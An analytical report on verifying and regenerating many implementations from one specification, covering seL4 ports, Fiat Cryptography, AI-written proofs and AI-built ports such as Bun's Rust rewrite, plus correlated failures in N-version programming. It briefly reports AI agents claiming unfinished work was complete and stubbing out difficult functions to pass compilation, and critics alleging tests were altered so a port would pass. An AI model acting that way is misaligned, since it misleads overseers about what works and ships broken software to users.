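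Heiser called 64-bit Arm "essentially a new port", despite the existing 32-bit version. In a comment under the blog post *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), he estimated that the proof for the C code still needed a few person-years of specialist work. In 2022 the developers copied the RISC-V design-level specification as a starting point for the 64-bit Arm one. McInerney (2024), in *seL4® verification*, lists the C proof as finished, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the security proofs followed. If Heiser's estimate was about right, the port took person-years of work even though the developers had already verified the C code on three other types of processor.

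A requirement can need a new kind of proof even when it stays the same. One of seL4's security properties is that a program can't learn another program's information without permission. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel also manages virtual processors and floating-point hardware, whose contents can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches from one program to another. According to Ryan Barry's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), the developers had to invent new proof techniques to deal with this.

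The kernel's machine code is easier to recheck. A new compiler version can produce a new implementation from the same C, but on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V the developers don't have to trust the compiler. A tool converts the C and the machine code into a common form, and an automatic solver proves them equivalent, one short stretch of code at a time. Extending the tool to 64 bits took considerable work, but nobody has to write a new proof for each compilation.

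The proofs don't cover all of the code. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, however, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the code that starts the machine and the code that controls hardware such as memory caches. A port has to replace much of this unverified code, so people have to review and test the replacement.

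New features can be harder to verify than ports. McInerney describes one that lets the kernel ration processor time between programs. It increased the code by about 15 percent, added new invariants, and affected existing ones. For example, one loop merges small portions of a program's time allowance until there is enough to continue. To prove that the loop always stops, the developers had to add a rule that every allowance is at least twice a fixed limit. They now maintain proofs for the kernel with and without this feature.

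### New circuit boards without new proofs

Some seL4 ports only move the kernel to a different circuit board with the same kind of processor. The memory and devices are at different addresses, but much of the kernel can stay the same. These ports should take almost no work, but at first they took more. *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* (Klein, 2023) reports that only six of the 32 supported platforms had proofs. The specification contained one board's addresses as fixed numbers, so changing a number could break the proof.

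An expert needed between a few days and a few weeks to update the proof for a new board. At two weeks each, the 26 unverified platforms would have taken a year. Each update also created another copy of the proof, which took more than six hours to check. When a later kernel change broke the proof, someone had to repair every copy. Klein considered this maintenance a bigger problem than the updates.

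The solution was to prove the result for a whole range of boards at once. Let a be the address where the kernel's memory begins. Instead of proving that the kernel conforms for one value of a, the developers prove a statement of the form

∀a: C(a) ⇒ the kernel conforms when its memory begins at a

where C(a) might require that a be a multiple of some power of two and lie between two limits. When someone ports the kernel to a new board, the build tools check whether its addresses meet these conditions.

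McInerney counted 18 verified configurations out of 32 in 2024. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2025), Klein reports that the verified share of Arm platforms rose from 13 to 90 percent within a year, and that one entirely new port needed no work from proof engineers. Someone still has to confirm that the numbers match the actual board, and Klein suggests doing this by testing. Boards that need different code, such as those with floating-point hardware, are also harder to cover with a single proof.

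### Cryptographic arithmetic for eighty primes

Developers of cryptographic software have even more reason to implement the same operations repeatedly. Secure web connections rely on arithmetic with whole numbers hundreds of bits long, where only the remainder after dividing by a large prime is kept. Programmers traditionally wrote separate code for each prime and each type of processor because general-purpose code was too slow.

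Proving each version separately repeats work too. One earlier verification project needed 27 times as many intermediate statements for multiplication modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the algorithm was the same. Erbsen, Philipoom, Chlipala and colleagues avoided this in their system, Fiat Cryptography, by proving the general algorithm once and generating the specialized code from it (*Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, 2019).

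The specification is very short because the behavior is simple. A computer stores a large number as a list of smaller ones, much as people write a number as a row of digits. If eval(x) is the number that the list x represents, and m is the prime, then a multiplication routine must satisfy

eval(mul(x, y)) mod m = (eval(x) × eval(y)) mod m

The implementations differ in how many digits they use and how large each digit can be, neither of which appears in the equation. For the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, a fast 64-bit version uses five digits of 51 bits each, while a 32-bit version uses ten digits that alternate between 26 and 25 bits.

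To avoid slow division, the code uses a shortcut for finding remainders. Suppose m = s − c, where s is a power of two and c is small. Any number can be written as a + s × b, and since s and c leave the same remainder when divided by m,

(a + s × b) mod m = (a + c × b) mod m

The same shortcut works with a power of ten. For example, 97 is 100 − 3, so s = 100 and c = 3. Since 1,234 is 34 + 100 × 12, its remainder when divided by 97 is 34 + 3 × 12 = 70. Erbsen and colleagues proved the rule in a few lines for all suitable values, and that proof covers every prime used with this method.

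The generator then fills in the prime and the number of digits and carries out every step that doesn't depend on the data. This removes the loops and lists and leaves a plain sequence of instructions, similar to what an expert would write. Another step calculates how large each intermediate result can become and chooses a storage size that can't overflow. Erbsen and colleagues proved the later processing steps correct once, for every program that goes through them.

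The system generated competitively fast code for 80 primes and several types of processor. Erbsen and colleagues conclude that the work grows with the number of algorithms, not the number of places where people use them. Some older primes don't suit the shortcut and needed another algorithm, with a proof that took more thought, but the team could still reuse many existing parts. The code was the fastest known in C, although the best handwritten assembly was modestly faster. Google adopted it in the cryptographic library behind Chrome and Android.

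Routines for different primes behave differently, so a routine for one of the 80 primes can't replace a routine for another. But an auditor reads a single equation with the prime as a parameter, so one audit of it covers every prime. The parcel carrier can't reduce the auditing of its tariff this way. If it replaced each of the 400 amounts in the rules with a parameter, somebody would still have to check 400 values.

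CryptOpt, a later tool that works with Fiat Cryptography, can optimize the generated code further under the same specification. It makes random changes to the assembly code and times the results on the actual processor. A verified checker then confirms that the fastest version still computes the same thing as the original. Trying another version takes only computer time, as with seL4's machine code, so both the specification and the proof can be reused with little new work.

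Fiat Cryptography and seL4 show that the effort needed for each verified implementation, c, depends heavily on how people verify it. If they write a new proof for each implementation, as they did for seL4's processors, c can stay at a few person-years. If they prove the generator correct, prove a result for all permitted parameter values, or build an automatic checker, c can fall almost to zero. These methods work best when the implementations differ in predictable ways. They help less when an AI system rewrites the whole program, because it may organize the program quite differently each time.

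### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems can reduce the work in the remaining cases by writing the individual proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an experiment with CertiRocq, a verified compiler. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, produced a 7,800-line correctness proof in about 96 hours with very little human involvement. The researcher involved had previously spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. The article also reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of proof.

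These projects show how quickly AI systems can now produce long proofs, but none of them measured how much work a port takes. The seL4 proofs are a more direct test. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system in which a language model suggests proof steps, and conventional tools repair rejected steps, rank alternatives and finish some of the easier parts. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

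The 77.6 percent figure doesn't measure how much of a port the system could do, because people had already formulated the benchmark's theorems and knew they were provable. In a port to a new processor, somebody first has to describe its page tables and work out which invariants hold, and a search can't find a proof of an invariant that is wrong.

The theorems that the system couldn't prove may also require most of the work. Klein and colleagues found that the length of a proof in seL4 grows roughly with the square of the size of the theorem's statement. At that rate, if three theorems of size 1 each have a one-page proof, a theorem of size 4 has a 16-page proof. An AI system that proves only the three small ones has proved 75 percent of the theorems but written only 3 of the 19 pages, or 16 percent. The failures in the benchmark may well have been concentrated among the large theorems, but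 the published result doesn't show whether they were.

Newer models will probably do better. GPT-6 Astra wrote a proof for the Djinnlang compiler, and the code and proof together cost about $1,950. The first seL4 proof was only about six times as long. A kernel is probably harder to verify per line because its C code manipulates memory directly, but even at fifty times the compiler's total cost, a proof would cost less than $100,000, which is much less than a few person-years of specialist work.

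If AI systems did most of the proof work, the specification would take more human work than the proof in each port. Suppose a port takes 42 person-months, 36 for the proof and 6 for writing and auditing the specification of the new processor's virtual memory. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the proof work, the port would take 9.6 person-months, including the 6 for the specification. If they did all of it, those 6 would remain. AI systems could help draft the new part of the specification, but people would have to audit it and test the hardware and startup code that the proof doesn't cover.

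Proof maintenance may be easier to automate than new ports. When a change to the kernel breaks many similar copies of a proof, the developers already know what each copy should establish, and the proof checker shows where each proof fails. An AI system can attempt repairs as often as necessary without anyone having to audit the specification again, as long as it can't change the theorem.

### Which software has many implementations

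People reimplement kernels and cryptographic arithmetic because hardware changes while the services other programs need from them stay much the same. Erbsen and colleagues describe a growing backlog of cryptographic algorithms waiting for experts to rewrite them. New processors create the same pressure to reimplement compilers. Published standards also lead to repeated implementations, as with web browsers and YAML, because several organizations want their own version.

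Arm has checked several of its processor designs against one machine-readable specification of its instruction set. The specification defines what each instruction does, but a small, cheap design and a large, fast one may execute it in very different ways. Engineers have to connect the specification to the internal workings of each design before they can compare the two. Checking therefore takes more repeated work than updating the specification, which changes mainly when Arm extends the instruction set.

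Even for software of this kind, there has to be demand for a new implementation. When someone asked in 2020 about verifying seL4 on the Power architecture, Heiser replied that it would take significantly more work than 64-bit Arm and that there was no demand for it. After more than fifteen years, seL4 has proofs for four main processor families, counting 32-bit and 64-bit Arm separately. Four is just enough to break even in the parcel carrier example with few revisions, but seL4's proofs took far more than the 5 days assumed there.

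Organizations can also spread the work of verification by running the same implementation in many places. Klein and colleagues designed seL4 to be general enough to configure for very different systems without verifying it again, and it has run on an autonomous helicopter and in space. Reusing a program usually takes less work than regenerating it, because copying it requires no new proof. A company that runs its calculator on fifty identical servers has fifty copies but only one implementation, so the specification saves no work on the other 49.

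A company usually has one implementation of an internal application at a time and replaces it only for a strong reason. Amazon Web Services had such a reason to replace its authorization engine, which decides whether to allow each request to the company's cloud services. It wrote a faster engine in Dafny that had to make the same decisions as the old one. Amazon first had to write a specification that matched the old engine's actual behavior, and it compared the two engines on a huge number of real requests. Later optimizations can reuse that specification and need only new proofs, and even a small gain in speed is valuable because the engine handles so many requests.

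Few internal applications run at that scale. The parcel carrier needs its calculator on its website and on its drivers' scanners, which makes two implementations. It needs four to break even, so it would have to rewrite or port the program twice more while the tariff stayed mostly the same.

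## What happened when AI systems built many implementations from one source

AI systems have made extra implementations so easy to produce that one developer can request five or ten just to see how well a single specification works for all of them. Most people who have tried this on whole programs checked the results with tests instead of proofs.

### A drawing program in five languages

In April and May 2026, Jason Hickey built a drawing program in the style of Adobe Illustrator five times, with Anthropic's Claude Code doing most of the programming. The program has 27 tools, 14 panels and 22 dialogs, though it lacks plugins and other features that professionals expect. Hickey (2026) estimates in *Jas* that the project took 120 to 160 evening hours, based on when he saved his changes.

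| Version | Lines of its own code |
|---|---:|
| Rust | 95,371 |
| Swift | 71,883 |
| OCaml | 69,043 |
| Python | 59,069 |
| Browser | 5,239 |

The browser version is a sketch with fewer features than the other four. All five share a 22,866-line YAML specification, which lists the panels, menus and tools and describes what happens when someone uses them. Each version contains an interpreter that reads the specification when the program starts and builds the windows from it. When Hickey adds an ordinary slider to the specification, it appears in every version without Claude writing any code for it.

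The specification is therefore also part of the running program. The five versions agree on whatever it covers for much the same reason that two programs using the same library agree, so this part of the project is closer to ordinary code sharing than to regeneration. Claude wrote separate code for whatever the YAML can't express, such as the drawing surface and gesture handling.

Hickey's main example is the color panel, where users mix and pick colors. Its specification is 890 lines long. The OCaml and browser versions needed essentially no code of their own for the panel, while the Swift version needed 59 lines and the Python version 123. The Rust version needed 1,309 lines because its toolkit draws elements such as color gradients in a way that didn't fit the YAML description.

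The method looks better in the panel than in the whole project. The panel has about 1.7 lines of separate code for every line of specification, while the whole project has 13. The ratios differ partly because the panel's count leaves out general code that all panels use, but also because much of a drawing program has no counterpart in the YAML.

### Five gaps in one panel

The versions sometimes behaved differently when Hickey tried the same actions in each. For example, a gray has no hue, so the specification left open what should happen to the hue when a user drags the saturation slider to zero. The Python and Rust versions reset it, and the OCaml and Swift versions kept it. A user who started with green and then dragged the slider back up got red in Python and Rust. Hickey noticed this within the first hour of testing the panel by hand and added a rule that the program must keep the hue.

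A similar gap involved printing colors. Three of the four full versions erased the amounts of cyan, magenta and yellow when a user turned black up to 100 percent, so turning black down again didn't restore the old color. Another gap involved a mode that allows only multiples of 51 as color values. Two versions rounded only the displayed value and saved a different one, and another rounded while the user dragged the slider, which made it jump. Two versions also filled the list of recent colors with every shade the slider passed through.

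The fifth case is less clearly a gap in the specification. In the Python version, typing a color code and pressing OK restored the old color. Hickey clarified when the dialog must reread what the user typed, but if the specification already required OK to apply the new color, this was an ordinary bug.

Hickey believes that most gaps appear when a second version contradicts the first, that a third version exposes some subtler ones, and that further versions mainly confirm earlier repairs. He gives no counts, but his examples allow a rough check. The four full versions split two against two on the hue and the recent colors, and three against one on the printing colors and the color code. Two versions picked at random would disagree with probability 2/3 on an even split and 1/2 on a three-to-one split, so they would expose 2.3 of these four problems on average. Three versions would expose 3.5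 on average.

This fits the idea that revisions become rarer after the first few implementations, at least for gaps that different versions fill differently. Claude wrote all the versions and tended to choose one interpretation without mentioning others, so some gaps may have gone unnoticed.

### What Hickey paid for once

Hickey argues that the cost of the specification is "paid once", which is nearly true of the parts the YAML covers. He had to revise the YAML at least five times for one of the 14 panels, but each revision was a small edit in one place.

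The five versions contain about 300,000 lines of separate code. Reading all of it in 160 hours would have meant reading nearly 1,900 lines an hour and doing nothing else. Hickey inspected some of Claude's changes, partly because it occasionally reported unfinished work as complete, but he relied mostly on about 4,600 automated tests and on trying the program himself. The automated tests could check a stored color but were much worse at detecting whether a slider jumped or a window looked wrong.

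Testing by hand became the slowest part of the project. The color panel alone has 98 numbered scenarios. At one minute each, testing them in five versions takes more than eight hours, and each new version adds more than an hour and a half.

This work raises c in the break-even formula because somebody has to test each new version. If the versions stay in use side by side, it also raises u, the term for each change to the specification, because every version has to be tested after a change. A new rule that affects ten scenarios takes Hickey one edit to the specification, but it requires ten checks with one version and 50 with five.

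Hickey doesn't divide the hours between the specification and the individual versions, so we can't calculate how many versions would make up for the time spent on the specification. He estimates that a competent developer without AI would need one to two years for a single version, though he admits that this isn't a controlled comparison. Measuring whether the shared specification saved time would require comparing the five AI-written versions with five that AI wrote without one, and the project had no such group. Another developer might also need longer than Hickey, who had used drawing programs since 1990 and co-written a book on OCaml.

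### Ten programs from one frozen specification

Hickey repaired the specification whenever the versions disagreed. Di Santi instead froze two specifications and had a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write ten LLVM IR programs from each. LLVM IR is a language close to processor instructions, and few people would want to read it. The model wrote each program directly from the specification, without seeing any earlier program.

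One specification, which resembles a tiny version of the parcel carrier's tariff, describes a program that adds up an order, subtracts a discount of up to 15 percent and adds the sales tax for a given place. It includes the kind of rounding rule that the carrier forgot, which rounds amounts exactly halfway between two cents to the even cent. The other specification has nine rules about which of four users may read, write or approve three resources, depending on the network and the hour. If one rule allows a request and another forbids it, the program must deny the request.

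Di Santi ran each pricing program on 1,013 cases and each authorization program on 1,020. In both sets, 1,000 cases were random and the rest covered chosen examples and invalid input. All 20 programs passed every case.

Ten passes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the model writes a faulty program with probability f, the chance of ten good ones in a row is

(1 − f)¹⁰

With a failure rate of 26 percent, all ten runs would still pass about 5 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence, Di Santi's result therefore rules out failure rates above 26 percent for each specification, but not a rate of 20 percent. To rule out rates above 1 percent, he would need 299 passes in a row. He acknowledges that ten runs leave the rate uncertain.

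A program that passes the tests can also be wrong on an input they don't cover. The authorization program accepts only 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 2,592 valid requests, and the rules allow just 66 of them. A program that refused every request would be right about 97 percent of the time, although the chosen examples would expose it. A smaller mistake could go undetected. One user, Carol, may read the payroll report from the company network between the hours of 9 and 17, but a faulty program might also let her read it at 8. None of the examples listed in the specification covers that request, and 1,000 requests drawn uniformly at random from the valid ones would include it only about a third of the time.

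The program is small enough that Di Santi could have tested all 2,592 valid requests and settled the question for every one. The tests also seem to fall short of the specification, which requires at least 14 chosen examples, while the results list 12.

The model also has few chances to make a mistake in a small program. Suppose it gets each rule wrong with probability 0.1 percent, independently of the others. Ten programs with nine rules each would then all be correct about 91 percent of the time, but a single program with the carrier's 400 rules would be correct only 67 percent of the time. A model that earned Di Santi's perfect score could therefore still get about a third of tariff calculators wrong.

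The experiment shows that human work per implementation can fall almost to zero when a program has exact answers and somebody has already written the tests. Luna wrote all 20 programs, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether another model would do as well.

### New code has to read old data

Neither of Di Santi's programs stores data between requests, but most business software keeps records. Di Santi uses the term "Regeneration Amnesia" for the problems that can arise when a company discards the program that wrote those records. The old code contained storage decisions that the specification may not mention.

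Suppose the parcel carrier's old calculator saved weights in grams, so a 2.5-kilogram parcel is in the database as 2,500. The regenerated calculator saves weights in kilograms. Both satisfy the tariff, which covers only prices. But when a customer disputes last month's invoice and the new program recalculates it, it reads the stored weight as 2,500 kilograms and adds the surcharge for heavy parcels. Tests that start with an empty database would never expose this error.

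Di Santi would have the generator produce a data conversion along with the new program, as GeneXus did. The conversion has to satisfy a condition of its own. For every old record r,

read_new(convert(r)) = read_old(r)

where read_old and read_new stand for what the old and new programs understand a record to mean. For the carrier's parcel, both sides must come to 2.5 kilograms.

The carrier can write this condition once, but each conversion depends on a particular pair of layouts. If it replaces its calculator nine times and the layout changes every time, it needs nine conversions, each run on data it must not lose. It could avoid them by keeping the old layout, which Chlipala's approach also allows. Ports that run at the same time and share a database have to use the same layout anyway. Di Santi didn't test any of this and calls it a major open challenge.

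### Compilers and interpreters with borrowed tests

For larger programs, developers have mostly relied on conformance suites that others had already written. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, a widely used free compiler. It could also build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

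The suites were a weak test of how good the compiled programs were. These programs ran more slowly than programs from GCC with all its optimizations off. One piece of Linux's x86 startup code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but it took more than 60 when compiled with Claude's compiler, so the compiler uses GCC for that piece. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project.

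Building Linux was a single enormous task, so the agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was probably in that selection, and an agent could narrow it down further. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. In effect, GCC was the specification for whatever the test suites didn't cover. Carlini spent most of his own effort on tests and feedback for the agents. By the end, the agents' fixes often broke something else.

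Developers have used Vercel's *just-bash*, a TypeScript version of Bash, as a source for further ports. The developer of *JustBash*, an Elixir version, produced it entirely by prompting Claude Opus 4.5. Breunig made a Python version, *just-bash-py*, using the test cases and feature descriptions from Vercel's version as a guide. In late January 2026, the Python version passed 2,641 tests and failed three. By February 18, it passed 2,870, failed none and skipped three, not counting a separate group of tests.

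The Python version still lacked six operations for working with tables, such as joining and grouping, so the absence of test failures didn't mean the program was complete. It also deliberately departs from Bash by adding a requirement of its own. AI models sometimes write symbols such as "&" in the coded form that web pages use, and the Python version corrects this by default. Vercel's original is still beta software.

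Pydantic's Monty, a Python interpreter written in Rust, differs more from the original. According to Breunig, the team gave an AI model many existing Python tests to satisfy. But Monty is for running short programs written by AI systems, and its developers never intended to support all of Python. When its author spoke to Talk Python, Monty didn't yet support classes, a basic way of organizing Python code, and he said he was amazed by how rarely language models needed them.

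A borrowed test suite is too large for such a program, because many of its tests check features nobody plans to add. Somebody has to decide which tests apply, and those decisions become part of the specification. Pydantic now publishes a list of every known difference between Monty and the standard Python interpreter. The developers still described Monty 0.0.21 as experimental.

### A rewrite that people use

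The largest of these rewrites was of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 they replaced 535,496 lines of Zig with Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated the program in 11 days, at a list price of about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5.

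The source in this case was the old code, and Bun's own tests were the conformance suite. These tests are written in TypeScript, so they don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the rewrite's success. If the tests had called Zig functions directly, the team would have had to port them too. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks, and the Rust version passed all of them before it replaced the Zig version.

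Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests. Heise's *AI Porting* reports that critics complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true, and changing a test doesn't always weaken it. One test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file without an error, so it failed the test. The test had probably turned an accidental limit of the Zig version into a requirement.

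The suite also missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One agent had left a placeholder number in the code that stores file names, which reduced the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. In another case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. Developers' own builds worked, but the released program sometimes failed to update a web page after its code changed. Neither case needed a new requirement, because Bun had handled both correctly before the port.

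Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust. He then watched the agents for most of the 11 days, read parts of the old and new code side by side, and changed the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked the agents to make every part compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones.

After the 11 days, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review, and people reviewed the repairs that came out of constant automated testing. The stable release came on August 20, which was 98 days after the new code had replaced the old. Piirainen documents a series of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open proposals for changes in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The release also included many new features, so the rewrite can't account for the whole delay.

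Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. But he says the team would never have done that and would have kept fixing bugs in the Zig version instead. The actual saving was therefore less than three engineer-years.

Bun also has to match Node.js, the older program it aims to replace, which has its own test suite. According to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the new release passes 403 of 415 Node tests for web traffic but only 22 of 110 for the debugging interface. So a program can pass all its own tests and still fall well short of matching the software it imitates.

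In October the team added a port of Microsoft's type checker, which finds mistakes in TypeScript programs before they run. Sumner had said in August that most proposed changes to Bun now came from "Claude prompting Claude", so AI agents probably wrote most of the port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the port passes all 51,210 of Microsoft's conformance tests and runs three to six times as fast as the original.

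The team didn't consider those tests sufficient for such a complicated program, so it also deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects, for instance by removing the libraries they depend on, and compared the two checkers' error messages. Each message had to match in error code, file and location. As Carlini did with GCC, the team used an existing implementation to settle questions the tests didn't cover.

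### Who paid, and what work remained

| Case | New implementations | What the shared specification or tests left uncovered | Human work for each implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickey's drawing program | Five | Most of about 300,000 lines of separate code | Trying out the features by hand |
| Di Santi's small programs | Ten of each | Stored data and running speed | Almost none |
| C compiler | One, for three processor types | Speed and size of the compiled programs | Building tests and tools for the agents |
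| just-bash | Three | Missing commands | Prompting and continued development |
| Monty | One | Intended differences from standard Python | Deciding which parts of Python to support |
| Bun in Rust | One | Very large projects and faults only in release builds | Days of supervision, then months of review and repair |
| Bun's type checker | One | Misconfigured projects | Designing a further comparison |

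Only Di Santi's programs reached ten implementations, and they were tiny. Most of the large programs gained one implementation. That one could still be worth its developers' effort, because other people had written most of the specification. GCC's developers wrote the torture tests for their own compiler, and Microsoft wrote the TypeScript tests for its own checker. S in the break-even formula was therefore close to zero for the people who borrowed these suites.

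This amortization across organizations works where a public language or a popular program gives many people a reason to want the same behavior, and where the owner of the tests shares them. Breunig expects some owners to stop sharing them, and jokes that companies will soon give away their code and charge for the tests, as SQLite does. A newcomer would then have to buy the tests or write its own.

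The parcel carrier can't borrow a test suite for a tariff that nobody else uses, but it could run a million parcels through both its old calculator and the new one and examine every difference in price. That would take little human time, although it would preserve any mistakes in the old calculator and couldn't check a rule that the old calculator never had. The drivers' scanners are more like Hickey's drawing program, because somebody has to pick up each new version and press the buttons.

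## How one error in the specification reaches every implementation

If the parcel carrier's old and new calculators follow the same wrong rule, they return the same wrong price, so comparing them doesn't expose the mistake.

Suppose the carrier's contracts add the heavy-parcel surcharge at 30 kilograms or more, but the author of the specification wrote "more than 30 kilograms". Every conforming calculator then leaves out the surcharge for a parcel of exactly 30 kilograms. A proof of conformance can't expose the mistake. If an AI system read the contracts and wrote a calculator that charged the right price, the proof would fail and the checker would reject the code.

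The missing rounding rule is a different kind of fault, because calculators that round differently return different prices, and comparing those prices reveals the gap. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* recommends testing a specification by giving it to two engineers or two AI models and checking whether users would see the same behavior. A rule could still be wrong even if the implementations agree, because agreement shows at most that the text is clear.

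*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a successful proof reveals about its specification. AI models wrote specifications and proofs for Rust functions in 762 tasks. Of the results the verifier accepted, only 42.3 percent also passed three checks of the specification itself, which looked for empty requirements, tried example inputs and compared it with a reference specification. The rest aren't all wrong, since a comparison can fail just because the prover didn't find a proof, but some clearly are. For example, one function had to return the shortest list in a collection, and its specification required the right length but not that the list come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it permitted the answer [9].

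The reference specifications had faults too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones and judged 36 of them probably defective. Eleven AI-written results had failed the comparison with one of these references. After the researchers added a missing requirement to that reference, ten of the eleven were equivalent to it.

### Programs that fail together

Computer scientists proposed in 1978 that separate teams should write several programs from one specification, run them all on the same input, and accept the majority's answer. This is N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. If each of three programs fails on 1 percent of inputs, and the failures are independent, then two or more fail together on only about 0.03 percent:

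3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

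Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

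In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models in total, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those then ran on a million inputs without failing. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Even when two faulty programs were in different languages, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs.

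Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but the points fit inside a circle of radius 5.

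Ron and colleagues traced some other failures to the specification. It doesn't make clear which of two angles a program should compare with a limit, and because of rounding, the choice occasionally changes the answer. This ambiguity remained even after the specification was corrected before 1986 and students wrote 27 implementations of it.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But some groups failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in the group make.

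### Same model or different models

A launch program is only one task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. If two programs fail independently, one on F₁ of T tests and the other on F₂, they should share F₁ × F₂ / T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share an average of 1.2 failures.

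On average, 65.9 percent of the pairs for a problem shared significantly more failures than this. For extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, the figure was 71.8 percent. Part of the overlap is probably because some tests are hard for any program, but the programs still fail together, which is a problem for anyone who relies on comparing them.

Using different models reduced the overlap but didn't eliminate it. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27 percent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 44 percent for programs from different models. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the style of the prompt hardly helped. Even failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs used the same incorrect shortcut.

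Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. It is unclear whether their remaining mistakes will overlap less. In their study, the failures of stronger models had less in common with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, as were models from the same developer.

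### Gaps that every program fills the same way

Comparing programs can also miss an underspecification if every program fills the gap in the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had three models repeatedly write a program for each task. One task was to find the largest value in a list that mixed numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

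In three standard collections of tasks, the models settled on a single wrong behavior for about 3, 11 and 32 percent of them. Some of these may be coding mistakes rather than misreadings. But when Richter and Papadakis used versions of one collection that had been deliberately made incomplete or ambiguous, the rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 50.

Asking the same model for more programs doesn't solve this, because even if they all behave identically, the carrier still doesn't know whether that behavior is what it wanted.

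Comparing implementations works well when implementers do make different choices, as it did for the five gaps in Hickey's color panel. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, had AI models search the specifications of 5G mobile networks for cases the rules leave open. Experts accepted 185 of the 197 findings. The team then tested two independently written programs, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, which behaved differently on 60 of the findings.

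In one case, a valid command to release a phone's data sessions contained an outdated session number. One program released a single session, while the other cut the phone's entire connection. Reading the specification revealed many more gaps than running the programs did, though some of the protocols have no second implementation.

### Whether repeated use finds the errors

A specification with many implementations also gets more use, which gives people more chances to notice a mistake. Customers, drivers and accountants all see the carrier's prices, and any of them might report a wrong one. The carrier can then correct one line and regenerate all its calculators, whereas ten separately written calculators might need ten different repairs.

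Suppose the specification has one wrong rule, each new implementation reveals it with probability q, and the carrier corrects it before making the next. Of ten implementations, the expected number that contain the error is

(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / q

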